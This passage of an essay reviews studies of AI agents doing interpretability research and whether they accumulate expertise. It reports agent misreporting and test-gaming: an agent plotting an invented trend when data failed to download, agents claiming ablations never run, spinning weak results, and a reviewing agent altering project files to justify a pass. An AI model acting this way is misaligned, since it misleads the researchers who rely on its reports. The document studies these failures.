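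The steering gap is partly due to the agents' tool, which reported only feature activity, so they could not try steering with a feature before submitting it. A person who knew SAEs well would expect some active features to have little effect on the output, but would still need to test to find out which ones. Tan and colleagues also used a fixed steering strength for the reference in each task, while for any other feature they tried several strengths on five practice prompts and chose the one that best produced the concept without making the text incoherent. This could have favoured either side, because the agents' features got a choice of strengths but the reference did not have to pass the coherence check.

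Some agents steered much better than the reference on one task, property listings. A feature that Sol and Grok 4.6 chose scored 90 and one that Kimi K3 chose scored 94, while the reference scored 39 and Opus 5 scored zero. But the judge also found that 33 and 53 per cent of the answers produced with the two high-scoring features were broken or badly repetitive.

Agents could also lose points by reading their results correctly. Sol found that the Portuguese reference feature was more active on an English text about the Portuguese language (33.67) than on two passages in Portuguese (20.96 and 26.81). Opus 4.8 found the same pattern with a French passage about Brazil (45.58) and a Portuguese passage (10.02). Tan and colleagues criticise the feature Opus 5 submitted for the same fault. Sol and Opus 4.8 each chose a different feature that was inactive on the non-Portuguese texts and steered about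 as well as the reference (88.8 and 84.4, against 85.0). But these features were less active overall, so their rank scores were only 4 and 31, which lowered their overall scores to 64 and 69, against 95 for the reference.

### General capability and practice

Tan and colleagues also compared the overall scores with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking of language models, and found a rank correlation of 0.80. Such a close link to general capability might suggest that practice contributes little to skill at reading SAE results.

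However, the correlation is based on only four models and leaves out Kimi K3, which scored highest. The two rankings of those four differ by a single swap, and two random rankings of four items would agree at least this closely one time in six. Each search was also independent, so practice during the benchmark could not have caused any of the differences between agents. Any earlier familiarity with these SAEs could only have come from the agents' training text.

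Practice during training might have helped agents interpret their measurements. Training a model on many research tasks could improve both its general ranking and its interpretation of experiments, which would produce the same correlation between the two. To find out whether practice helps, researchers would have to vary it, for example by comparing a model's first search in an SAE with its eleventh.

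### What practitioners report

Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported similar mistakes after several months of using agents in its own research. In *You and Your Research Agent* (2025), it wrote that models lack the "tacit expertise" to judge when to accept a negative result or distrust a result that looks too good, and that they usually err towards optimism.

One agent in Goodfire's account could not download a dataset, so it made a figure of the trend it expected the data to show. The failed download was a problem with its tools, but the agent knew the figure contained no data, so better tools or more experience would not be the main remedy for making such a figure.

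In another of Goodfire's examples, which is closer to a lack of familiarity, agents called an F1 score of 0.5 a "meaningful signal". F1 combines the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it catches. If half of the texts contain the target, always answering yes gives an F1 of 0.67, so 0.5 is poor. If only one text in a hundred contains it, always answering yes gives 0.02, and 0.5 is fairly good. Someone used to F1 scores would ask how common the target is before judging the result. However, Goodfire regards such cases as misleading spin on a negative result, and an agent could spin a result that it understood.

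Agents also accepted 100 per cent accuracy as a breakthrough when a bug had caused it. An experienced researcher would suspect a bug, because real experiments of this kind rarely give perfect results. This mistake is more consistent with a lack of familiarity than the invented figure is.

Goodfire found that the biggest single improvement came from giving agents a notebook, which keeps a model loaded between experiments. Agents could then correct a small error without starting again. This would presumably have helped with failures like those in HyVE, where about half of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code did not work. To catch errors of judgement, Goodfire added a second agent to criticise the first. In one case, GPT-5 found a mistake in Claude Sonnet 4's experiment by reading the transcript. Both models are now old, and Goodfire expected many of the problems to disappear as models improved.

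In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about reviewing the work of interpretability agents, Chenhao Tan (2025) described an agent studying a circuit like the one for indirect object identification (the "Mary and John" task). To validate its circuit, the agent wrote code that checked whether a component was on the list it had been given, but never ran the model. Tan attributes this to missing "meta-knowledge", meaning that the agent didn't understand what validation is. The agent may instead have done the minimum needed to satisfy an instruction to validate. Asking the agent's underlying model, in a fresh session, whether checking a list can validate a circuit would help distinguish these explanations.

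He also reported that some agents claimed to have run ablations when their code contained none, and that some presented checks as causal when they had changed nothing in the network. A researcher who confuses observing a component with intervening on it lacks a basic understanding that practice usually teaches. Claiming an ablation that never took place is at best careless, since the agent's own code contradicts the claim.

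### Reviewing the work by running it

Chenhao Tan and several colleagues expanded this reviewing into a larger study, *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026). They built MechEvalAgent, which reads an interpretability project's report, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results and completes a checklist. They applied it to 30 projects. Agents had produced ten that repeated published findings and ten on open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. Human researchers had produced the other ten.

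One agent tried to repeat the discovery of the circuit for Mary and John. It measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name its circuit preserved and got −4.2 per cent, which means the circuit slightly preferred the wrong name. The agent concluded that this result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it remembered the published answer, in which case what it had read made it worse at interpreting its own result.

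In a project on unanswerable questions, another agent claimed to have found an important circuit. In its own tests, removing the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. The agent ignored the result of this comparison, which an inexperienced researcher might have forgotten to make.

Some mistakes made an agent's work look worse than it was. In a project on acronyms, the agent used only the first 20 examples to measure how well its circuit matched the model, and did not say so. It reported a correlation of 0.66, while MechEvalAgent got 0.72 on the full set. The shortcut lowered the reported correlation, which suggests carelessness rather than an attempt to improve the result.

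A reviewer who reads only the report may also blame an agent's judgement for a fault in its tools. In a project on uncertainty, a human reviewer criticised an agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without giving a reason. The code showed that the agent had switched only after another model failed to load.

MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers found and reported 51 more. It ran on Claude Code, and Bai and colleagues built both it and the research agents with Goodfire's notebook tool. An agent assigned to review could therefore find many of the errors that a similar agent had made while doing the research, which suggests that the research agents often had the knowledge to see their mistakes but did not apply it. The evidence is limited because each project had only one human reviewer, who was also a co-author of the paper. MechEvalAgent also tended to avoid failing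 verdicts, and in early runs it sometimes changed a project's files to justify a pass. Bai and colleagues ran each review three times and counted an item as passed only if it passed every time.

The human projects also failed many checks, passing 78.9 per cent, compared with 75.0 per cent for the agents' replications and 75.7 per cent for their open-ended projects. One human project had no code for an experiment described in its paper, and another included a notebook that would not open. The clearest difference was that six of the ten human projects reported uncertainty, for example with error bars or statistical tests, while none of the agents' 20 did. The human projects accompanied finished research papers, so their authors probably had more time and more reason to add error bars. Language models can explain what an error bar is, so the agents probably knew about error bars but were not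 in the habit of using them.

### Seeing a problem and acting on it

Research outside interpretability suggests that agents often notice a problem without acting on it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed the evidence for the correct answer from biological data, then tested agents on that data. The Claude agents noticed that the evidence was missing, but they still gave the original answer often enough to earn 77 per cent of the benchmark's credit.

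*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that had to identify a molecule from measurements of its hydrogen atoms. The structure it proposed would give a signal from six hydrogens, but the measured signal came from three. The agent wrote down the mismatch and kept the structure. Noticing odd results is part of familiarity, and the agent did that here, but like GLM-5.2 with its patient history, it didn't act on what it noticed.

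Agents may explain away a bad result because they have already committed to an approach. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that declared "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the standard method. Agents in that study tended to blame poor results on their settings or too little training rather than on the approach. MAIA's confirmation bias was perhaps an earlier form of the same problem.

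Agents also misread results for reasons other than optimism. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher's account of working with Claude Opus 4.6, describes an experiment in which Claude confidently announced that its idea did not work, when a bug had kept it from testing the idea at all. When the researcher told it to check whether the code was running, Claude found the bug and repeated the experiment. Claude could diagnose the problem but did not suspect one until the researcher did. Learning to suspect such problems is a large part of what a researcher gains from experience, so it is harder here than in the Portuguese case to tell carelessness from a lack of familiarity.

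Bad tools are becoming a less convincing explanation for agents' mistakes in interpreting their results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed all but one of the problems they met in their computing environment. They could also criticise their own work. In one project, the agent's final review made much the same point as a human expert's main complaint, which was that the project generalised too far from a few experiments.

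Random variation is harder to deal with because it can't be detected from a single result. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined how agents judged their own experiments. In one task, rerunning the same configuration changed a model's loss (its error in training) by more than most of the agents' modifications did. The agents claimed improvements several times more often than they made them, and 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on an improvement that wasn't real. An engineer who had worked on that system for weeks would know roughly how much the loss varies by chance. A newcomer can find out by running one configuration several times before changing anything, as the strongest human experts did in TasteVal.

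## What an agent keeps from one investigation to the next

An agent that reruns one configuration until it knows how much the loss varies has learned something about that system. If it has to find this out again the next day, it is still a newcomer. To measure carry-over, researchers could give two copies of an agent the same new network, tools and budget, and let only one of them keep what it learned from an earlier network:

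$$\text{carry-over} = Q_{\text{kept}} - Q_{\text{fresh}},$$

where $Q$ is the quality of a copy's work on the new network. If the fresh copy correctly describes 12 of 20 attention heads and the other copy describes 15, the carry-over is three heads. It can also be negative, because an agent may expect the new network to resemble the old one when it doesn't.

An agent can keep experience in the text in front of it, in notes and code that it saves, or in its weights.

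### Why thousands of experiments do not make an experienced agent

The agent that Haklay and colleagues built made thousands of tool calls, but it spread them over more than 400 separate analyses of single components. No analysis could draw on another, so the agent's experience of the network was always limited to the experiments on one component. If it identified a previous-token head in one analysis, it could not use that finding in another to interpret the induction head that depends on that head. Claude later sorted the finished descriptions into groups without running any experiments, so if comparing two heads raised a new question, the agent could not investigate it.

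Each model in the benchmark by Tan and colleagues ran 60 searches. Claude Opus 5 tested roughly 4,800 features across its searches, but it couldn't see the results of one search during another. Notes kept between searches might have helped. If the cat and Portuguese tasks used the same SAE, a note that feature 19127 responds to ordinary English text would have let the model skip that feature in a later search.

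Tan and colleagues had a good reason to keep the runs separate, because they wanted to measure how much each model's score varies by chance. Across three runs, the standard deviation of the overall score was 0.41 for Opus 5 and 7.40 for GPT-5.6 Luna. If the models had read their earlier runs, any carry-over would have been mixed up with this variation. But the design also means that a model starts its sixtieth search without anything it learned in the previous 59.

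### The text of the current run

During a run, an agent keeps whatever is in its context, including its hypotheses, commands and results, so it can learn from them as it works. For example, Opus 5 used a result from earlier in the same search to reject the feature that responded to "Copycat killer".

Some of what an agent knows at this stage may be tacit. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Opus 5 predicted results much better after reading records of past experiments, even at its lowest reasoning setting, so it may have picked up regularities that it never put into words. An agent could likewise have a tacit sense of which patching scores are normal for a particular network.

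When the run ends, the agent loses all of this, because its weights have not changed. A fresh copy that reads the complete log is in the same position as the agent that produced it, like agent B in the earlier comparison, but the log may be too long to fit in the context. If each experiment and the reasoning around it take up 5,000 tokens, 200 experiments fill a context of a million tokens, and six weeks of work would probably need much more. The agent then has to drop part of the log or summarise it, and a summary contains only what the agent thought was worth writing down.

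### Notes and code

An agent can use saved notes in later runs, even if it switches to a different model. *OPERA* (2026) describes a Claude agent that designs amplifier circuits. A human designer taught it with plain language, lecture slides, short recipes and worked examples, and five files hold the lessons, on subjects such as component sizing and chip layout. The designer developed the files with Claude Opus 5.5 and then used them with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, without extra training for either. However, the files contain a person's experience, not the agent's, and the agent still presents two or three simulated options at each decision point, presumably because the files leave out some of the designer's judgement. Among interpretability systems, Mechanist keeps files of its findings and open questions.

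Notes omit whatever the writer did not know was important. The people who built the first TEA lasers could not have recorded the inductance of a part they thought insignificant. Tacit knowledge, almost by definition, cannot be written down as advice. But an agent can save its raw results, and a later reader can form its own expectations from them. Code can also preserve habits. A script can repeat every baseline five times, or test for backup heads after every harmless ablation, whether or not the agent thinks to do so.

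In the study by Wang and colleagues, records from other systems helped Opus 5 less than records from the same system. If the same holds for interpretability experiments, an agent's old records will help it less with a new network than with an unexamined part of a familiar one. The agent would also have to decide which of its old results are relevant to the new network.

Stored experience can also do harm. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, more than half of the agents' follow-up experiments built on an improvement that was not real. An agent that saved such a result as a finding would pass the error to every later run that read the note. Barez and colleagues warn that an automated system can repeat one systematic error across all the features it analyses, and that models may report positive results selectively. An agent's notes about its own work could have the same bias.

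Even careful conclusions go out of date. In 2023, *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed an explanation of how networks learn group operations such as modular addition. Barez and colleagues recount that other researchers argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025, they add, a third group showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader account. An agent that had saved the 2023 explanation as settled might have interpreted new networks wrongly for two years. If it had saved the measurements, it could have tested each new account against them. Barez and colleagues also advise repeating earlier analyses when developers fine-tune the target model, since the old findings may no longer hold.

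### Training as practice

An agent could most easily keep tacit knowledge in its weights, because training can change them without anyone putting the knowledge into words. But the agent would have no record of where an expectation learned this way came from, so it could not check the expectation against the original result. It would also lose the expectation when developers replaced the model. As far as their developers report, the interpretability agents described so far had fixed weights throughout, so the closest examples of learning through practice are models that researchers train to read a network's activity.

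Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about lists of numbers taken from inside a network. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. The researchers run the original model on some text and record its activity $v$ at one or more tokens. They then give the oracle a prompt with placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, they add the recorded activity to the oracle's own activity $h$ at each placeholder:

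$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The formula scales $v$ to the same length as $h$. For example, if $h$ has length 10 and $v$ has length 40, the oracle receives $v$ at a quarter of its original length. The oracle answers in words, and training adjusts its weights to make the correct answer more likely.

The training set had about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions a model was following, such as an order to talk like a pirate. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text or predicted the words just before or after the recorded activity. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, took only ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

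Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this practice carried over to changed networks by running the oracles on fine-tuned copies of the models they had been trained to read. The oracles had not been trained on activity from any fine-tuned model. Some copies had been fine-tuned to play Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21 per cent of the time, even though it did not appear in the text, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. On another task, in which a model follows a hidden instruction, the oracles scored 59 per cent and the best earlier method of that kind scored 52 per cent.

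A harder test used copies that had learned facts about 100 invented people. The researchers gave a copy only the text "My name is" and a person's name, then asked the oracle about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without training to about 14 per cent with the full training set. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent, but its accuracy did not clearly depend on which training set was used. The scores may be low partly because the copies often failed to confirm in yes-or-no questions what they could state in open ones.

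Varied training helped more than the same amount of narrow training. Karvonen and colleagues trained two oracles on 400,000 examples each. The first oracle's examples were all questions about instructions and classification, while 60 per cent of the second's involved predicting nearby words. The second did better on most tests, although fewer of its examples resembled the test questions.

This is better evidence of carry-over than any of the agent studies, but the oracles practised under easier conditions than researchers do. Each training example came with the correct answer, and the oracles never chose what to measure. They also often guess wrong and do not signal their uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues concede that a user who gets only an answer cannot examine the mechanism behind it or build "cumulative understanding" of how models work. So an oracle could become very familiar with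 a network without passing that familiarity on to its users.

An oracle may also answer correctly without knowing much about networks. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activity and answer from that text. The Taboo and invented-people tests avoid this problem because the answer is not in the text. To improve the oracles, the paper proposes better conversational training data, activity from several layers and tokens at once, and text that the target model wrote itself.

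More practice on one network does not always help. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained several oracles with the same recipe, varying only whether the activations came from the original Qwen3-8B or a copy trained to play Taboo. Oracles trained on the Taboo copies developed blind spots for particular concepts.

### Whether a trained reader helps an agent

An agent with no practice of its own could consult an oracle, much as a new researcher might ask a colleague who knows the network. In one of the 2025 tests, an agent had to work out how fine-tuning had changed a model. An oracle's description helped the agent about as much as a specialised method that had to be tuned for each task. Asking the oracle more questions did not improve the agent's score.

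That test used behaviour that researchers had implanted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour that arises without anyone implanting it. In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program with a function called randomNum. Its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the function returns values from 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after an investigating agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the original names were evidently the cause.

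The researchers collected many such cases and turned them into claims that a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims came from ideas the investigating agent had thought worth testing, so they were not obviously wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each conversation and estimated how likely the claim was to be true. In some versions of the test, it could also make as many as five calls to an activation oracle, an SAE, or a tool that describes a network's activity in ordinary language.

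None of the tools improved its predictions, and the result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help either. This was the closest the study came to letting an agent practise with its tools, although the practice changed only the prompts and settings, not the predictor's weights. Barez and colleagues cite the study as evidence that current tools of this kind do not clearly help interpretability agents.

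The tools sometimes helped the predictor, for example by revealing an association that the model had memorised, but at other times they misled it, and the two effects cancelled out. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For true claims, the tool that describes activity in ordinary language identified one as the cause of the other only 0.6 per cent of the time.

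This may explain why oracles do better with implanted secrets. A Taboo word stands out because it is active inside the model even though nobody has mentioned it. In randomNum, the words "max" and "min" are already in the prompt, and the predictor has to determine what they cause. An oracle trained to report what a network represents has not been trained to predict those effects.

The result does not rule out a benefit from other tools. The predictor could not patch or steer the network, because doing so would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Some outcomes may also be impossible to predict from the conversation and activity alone.

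### Training a model on experiments about itself

Karvonen and colleagues then used the same kind of experiment to train models. They showed a model one of its own conversations, asked whether a given edit would have changed what it did, and rewarded correct answers. Claude Opus had designed the experiments for Qwen3-8B, while Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, investigated itself.

The larger model got the practice closest to a human researcher's, since one copy chose experiments and another learned from their outcomes. But the experiments changed only prompts, not components, so the model learned about behaviour rather than its own circuits.

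Both models became much better at predicting the outcomes of experiments they had not seen, including some on conversations from a different source. They also improved on an unfamiliar task, which was to judge whether removing a hint from a prompt, such as a professor's supposed answer, would change their reply. On the unseen experiments, practice made them about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, but not clearly better, at ranking true claims above false ones. Opus had no training on either model.

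Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on experiments about themselves and about each other. The models predicted each other's behaviour as well as their own, which suggests that they learned from the experimental records rather than from inside knowledge of themselves. However, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) report that Li and colleagues trained models to explain SAE features and the effects of activation patching, and found that a model explained its own computations better than a different model did. The tasks differ, and a model may have an advantage in explaining its own components but not in predicting its own behaviour.

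Training the models to explain their behaviour in words worked less well. The larger model improved from 59 to 68 per cent at saying when a hint had influenced its answer, but the smaller one did not improve. On new cases, the explanations helped weak models predict what the trained model would do, but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Wen and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained GPT-4.1 with and without written reasoning. Practice may improve a model's predictions without giving it anything reliable to write in its notes.

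Barez and colleagues write that a model may produce an explanation that sounds right because it resembles how people explain themselves, and that training a model to report its internal processing can reduce its general ability. An interpretability agent trained on its own past explanations could also learn its earlier mistakes. Training it on measured outcomes would reduce this risk, because an experiment's outcome does not depend on how the agent explains it.

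### The dispute over continual learning

Continual learning means improving through use after initial training. Some people think its absence is a serious weakness of deployed models. A new employee who makes a mistake on Monday is less likely to make it on Friday, while a model with fixed weights will repeat it unless someone adds a correction to its context. In his research agenda, Barez similarly describes learning from context as temporary. Others reply that a model with a long context and good notes does not need to change its weights, since it can read about Monday's mistake before starting work on Friday.

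The prediction studies give each side some support. Wang and colleagues found that records in the model's context were enough to improve its predictions, but Wen and colleagues found that access to earlier papers was not enough and the model needed training. The results may differ because the models had to learn different things. Records from one system give a model the details it needs to predict that system's next result. A general sense of which ideas tend to work may depend on thousands of varied cases, too many to read before each prediction.

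Interpretability probably involves both. An agent could learn from notes that feature 19127 is useless, but it might need training to become generally suspicious of features that are active on everything. Tan and colleagues' tasks could be used to test this directly, because many of them share an SAE. One copy of a model could do these tasks in sequence with no memory, a second could keep notes, a third could reread its full logs, and developers could retrain a fourth on its results after each task. If the order of the tasks varied from run to run, the copies' scores on their final tasks would show how much each form of memory had carried over.

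## The argument that familiarity takes years of human experience

An agent that kept full logs, or that developers retrained after every task, would still have only days or weeks of experience behind it. Some people think this is too little, however well the agent keeps it. Their argument has three premises:

- Human experts needed years of work to become familiar with their subject.
- Nothing quicker, and nothing of another kind, can replace those years.
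- Agents have had nothing equivalent to them.

If all three are true, agents lack familiarity, and a week of experiments will not give it to them.

This argument combines claims from different writers. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* says that familiarity takes years, and *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* says that reading cannot replace those years. Times Higher Education's *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable* draws the conclusion for one kind of research judgement, arguing that language models propose credible research questions but struggle to tell which are worth pursuing without expertise "developed through study and research". Training on papers is at least something like study, so this version of the argument depends mostly on the need for experience of doing research.

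### What the years provide

The best-known evidence that expertise takes years comes from chess. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports Chase and Simon's 1973 estimate that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight and needs about ten years of serious play, or 10,000 hours, to learn them. That works out at five to ten patterns an hour.

On this account, stored patterns make the player good, and a person takes ten years to store them. Simon later defined intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A faster learner would then need fewer years. In 2017, for example, DeepMind's program AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and became stronger than the best existing chess program within a day of playing against itself. However, it played millions of games, so it needed much less time than a person but far more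 experience. AlphaZero also learned by updating its weights, which an interpretability agent with fixed weights cannot do.

The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that skill depends less on years of experience than on deliberate practice, which means exercises that target a particular weakness and give feedback on it, often with a teacher. But when Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald pooled the available studies in 2014, deliberate practice accounted for only roughly a quarter of the variation in performance at games and about 1 per cent or less in professions. Practice could still be useful in professions, since nearly everyone in such studies has had a lot of it, but these figures make it hard to infer somebody's skill from the time they have put in.

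Experience can also be passed on through teaching. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at a second hospital, then built a course to teach them to newcomers.

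The course may not make a new nurse as skilled as an experienced one, but it passes on some knowledge that had been tacit. An interpretability researcher who distrusts a patching result without knowing why could go through the same kind of questioning, and an agent could read the answers.

Familiarity in interpretability cannot require ten years, because transformers date from 2017 and nobody has worked with them for that long. Researchers gained whatever familiarity they have with these networks in less time than it takes to become a chess master.

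### When practice makes judgement reliable

Long experience does not always produce good judgement. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, whose long-term forecasts were no better than those of people who only read newspapers. They also cite a review in which James Shanteau found expertise in chess masters, test pilots and livestock judges, but poor performance by experienced stockbrokers and clinical psychologists.

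They conclude that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. First, the environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what the expert can observe and what happens next. There are usually signs that a burning building is about to collapse, while public information is almost useless for predicting next year's share price. Second, the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

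People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback, and psychologists call environments where this happens "wicked". Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, and he infected them because he did not wash his hands in between. His predictions kept coming true, so every year of practice made him more confident.

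Prolonged practice is still on the list, as defenders of the argument that familiarity takes years can point out, but it is there because people need to make many attempts and have them corrected. The number of attempts in a year depends on how quickly the corrections arrive.

### Feedback from a network

A trained network meets these conditions well if the skill is predicting measurements. Its weights are fixed, so the relationships inside it do not change while someone is learning them, and Shanteau found that experts do better with stable subjects. On a small model, getting a patching score takes seconds. An agent that wrote down a prediction before each patch could receive thousands of clear corrections in a week, though it would need some way to retain them.

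Feedback on explanations is much worse, because often nobody knows the right answer. Even published labels can be wrong, as Haklay and colleagues found when they checked a supposed previous-token head. An agent that practised by comparing its answers with published labels would learn to repeat their mistakes.

Steering can closely reproduce the physician's error. Suppose an agent guesses that a direction represents refusal, adds it to the model's activity, and sees the model refuse. The result seems to confirm the guess, but the agent caused the refusal by adding the direction, and a direction that represents danger might have had the same effect. If the agent tests a hundred directions this way and never checks when the model uses them on its own, it will get a hundred quick confirmations and no evidence that the method is unsound.

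Skill at one task can also create false confidence in another. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some tasks in a job but not others. A financial analyst may get good feedback on short-term judgements about a company, then feel equally sure about its long-term prospects, where feedback is late and ambiguous. Similarly, an agent could learn to predict how far a model's performance will fall when a head is ablated, and then become overconfident about what the head is for.

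*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many tasks in AI safety research are hard to supervise, so automated work on them will contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and everyone will end up falsely confident. Explaining a circuit that nobody understands seems to be one of these tasks.

Developers could improve the feedback by having agents practise on networks with known answers, like the 84 that Khan and colleagues built from short programs. It is uncertain how much this practice would help with natural networks. Gemini did best of four models on the artificial networks and worst on Llama.

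This also weakens the premise about human experts. Interpretability researchers have worked for years on the same networks, and they too lack known answers to check their explanations against. Their experience has probably made them good at predicting measurements and spotting bugs, because they can find out when they are wrong by running the network or the code. There is less reason to think it has made them reliable at judging which explanation is true.

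### Two years of experiments and one week

A researcher who runs ten small experiments a day, 220 days a year, would run 4,400 in two years. An agent that runs one every two minutes, day and night, would run 5,040 in a week. These rates are invented, but the agent's is plausible for small experiments, since Haklay's agent made 6,382 tool calls in its study.

By this count, the agent has more experience after a week than the researcher has after two years. But earlier results help with the next experiment only if the agent or the researcher can draw on them when interpreting it.

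| | Earlier results available at the end |
|---|---|
| The researcher | up to 4,400, less what she has forgotten |
| The agent, if training or good notes preserve everything | up to 5,040 |
| The agent, in one long run with a context of a million tokens | about 200 |
| The agent, in separate investigations of 14 experiments each | 14 |

The third row assumes, as before, that each experiment uses 5,000 tokens. The last row uses the average number of tool calls Haklay's agent made per component. The week then consists of 360 short investigations, and the researcher has about 300 times as much experience to draw on as the agent has in any one of them. Even if she has forgotten nine-tenths of her results, she has about 30 times as much.

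The same week of work can put the agent slightly ahead of the researcher or far behind her, depending on how its developers store its results. The count also treats all experiments as equally informative. The comparison changes if the agent spends half its week on near-duplicate experiments, or if the researcher spends a year on a faulty measurement.

The premise that agents lack the equivalent of years of work is therefore plausible for agents that start afresh on each component, but doubtful for models that learn from many results in training. Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles, for instance, trained on about a million examples, far more than a person could study in two years, although each example was simpler than an experiment.

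### Learning a game by playing it

A direct way to test how fast a system becomes familiar with something is to put it in an unfamiliar world without instructions. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) does this with simple video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has a few possible actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. It has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, then combine what it has learned to solve later, harder levels.

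The scoring rewards learning from few actions. If a person completes a level in $h$ actions and the system needs $a$, the system's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap slightly above 1. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. The human figure is the action count of a player near the middle of those who completed the level, such as the third best of five. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The designers aimed for games that people could solve within about 20 minutes.

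When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score was 0.50 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation stopped a system once it had used about five times as many actions as a typical person, and a system that finished every level just inside that limit would score about 4 per cent. The leading models scored far lower because they failed to complete most of the levels, not just because they were slow.

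In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. A system could get this score by finishing every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the human baseline, or by playing some games as well as people and failing others. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a second harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. This suggests that much of Astra's remaining difficulty lay in keeping track of what it had already seen.

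The low scores in March may have had causes besides slow learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports that once researchers had translated five of the games into text, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.40 per cent at the release, beat them in about as many steps as people did. The 25 public games are easier than the others, and these five were presumably among them, since *Schema* (2026) notes that the others are not open to general academic use. The ARC Prize Foundation denies that the visual format was the obstacle. With a harness that other researchers had built for the public games, Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at zero on another.

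Some of the later gain could also come from practice before the test. The foundation believes that leading models had trained on large numbers of puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks, and it warns that developers could also train models on generated games. This possibility probably makes little difference to the argument from duration. If Astra learned the games as it played, it became familiar with them very quickly. If it had already practised on thousands of similar games, its developers had given it something equivalent to long experience without taking years to do so.

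Neither explanation shows that an agent would keep what it learned. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* cites an experiment by researchers at Epoch AI, who gave Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a scratchpad for lessons from a complex board game. The models did not improve over 30 attempts.

These results transfer to interpretability only in part. They are good evidence that a current model can learn to predict a small, regular system by acting on it. But each game has rules that untrained people can discover in minutes, and players can see when they have won. Training doesn't ensure that a language model's circuits are that easy to discover, and the network gives no signal that an explanation is correct. *DiG-bench* also cites a study closer to circuit analysis, in which agents had to work out the rules of hidden programs and equations, and reports that choosing their own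 interventions helped "only patchily".

### Competing with researchers on scored tasks

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared agents with people who had the kind of experience the argument requires. The work, partly done at Anthropic, covered ten ways a language model can misbehave, such as flattering users or inventing facts. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train the misbehaviour out of a small model. For up to 48 hours, they repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and saw its score on several benchmarks.

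The 28 human researchers averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas on seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

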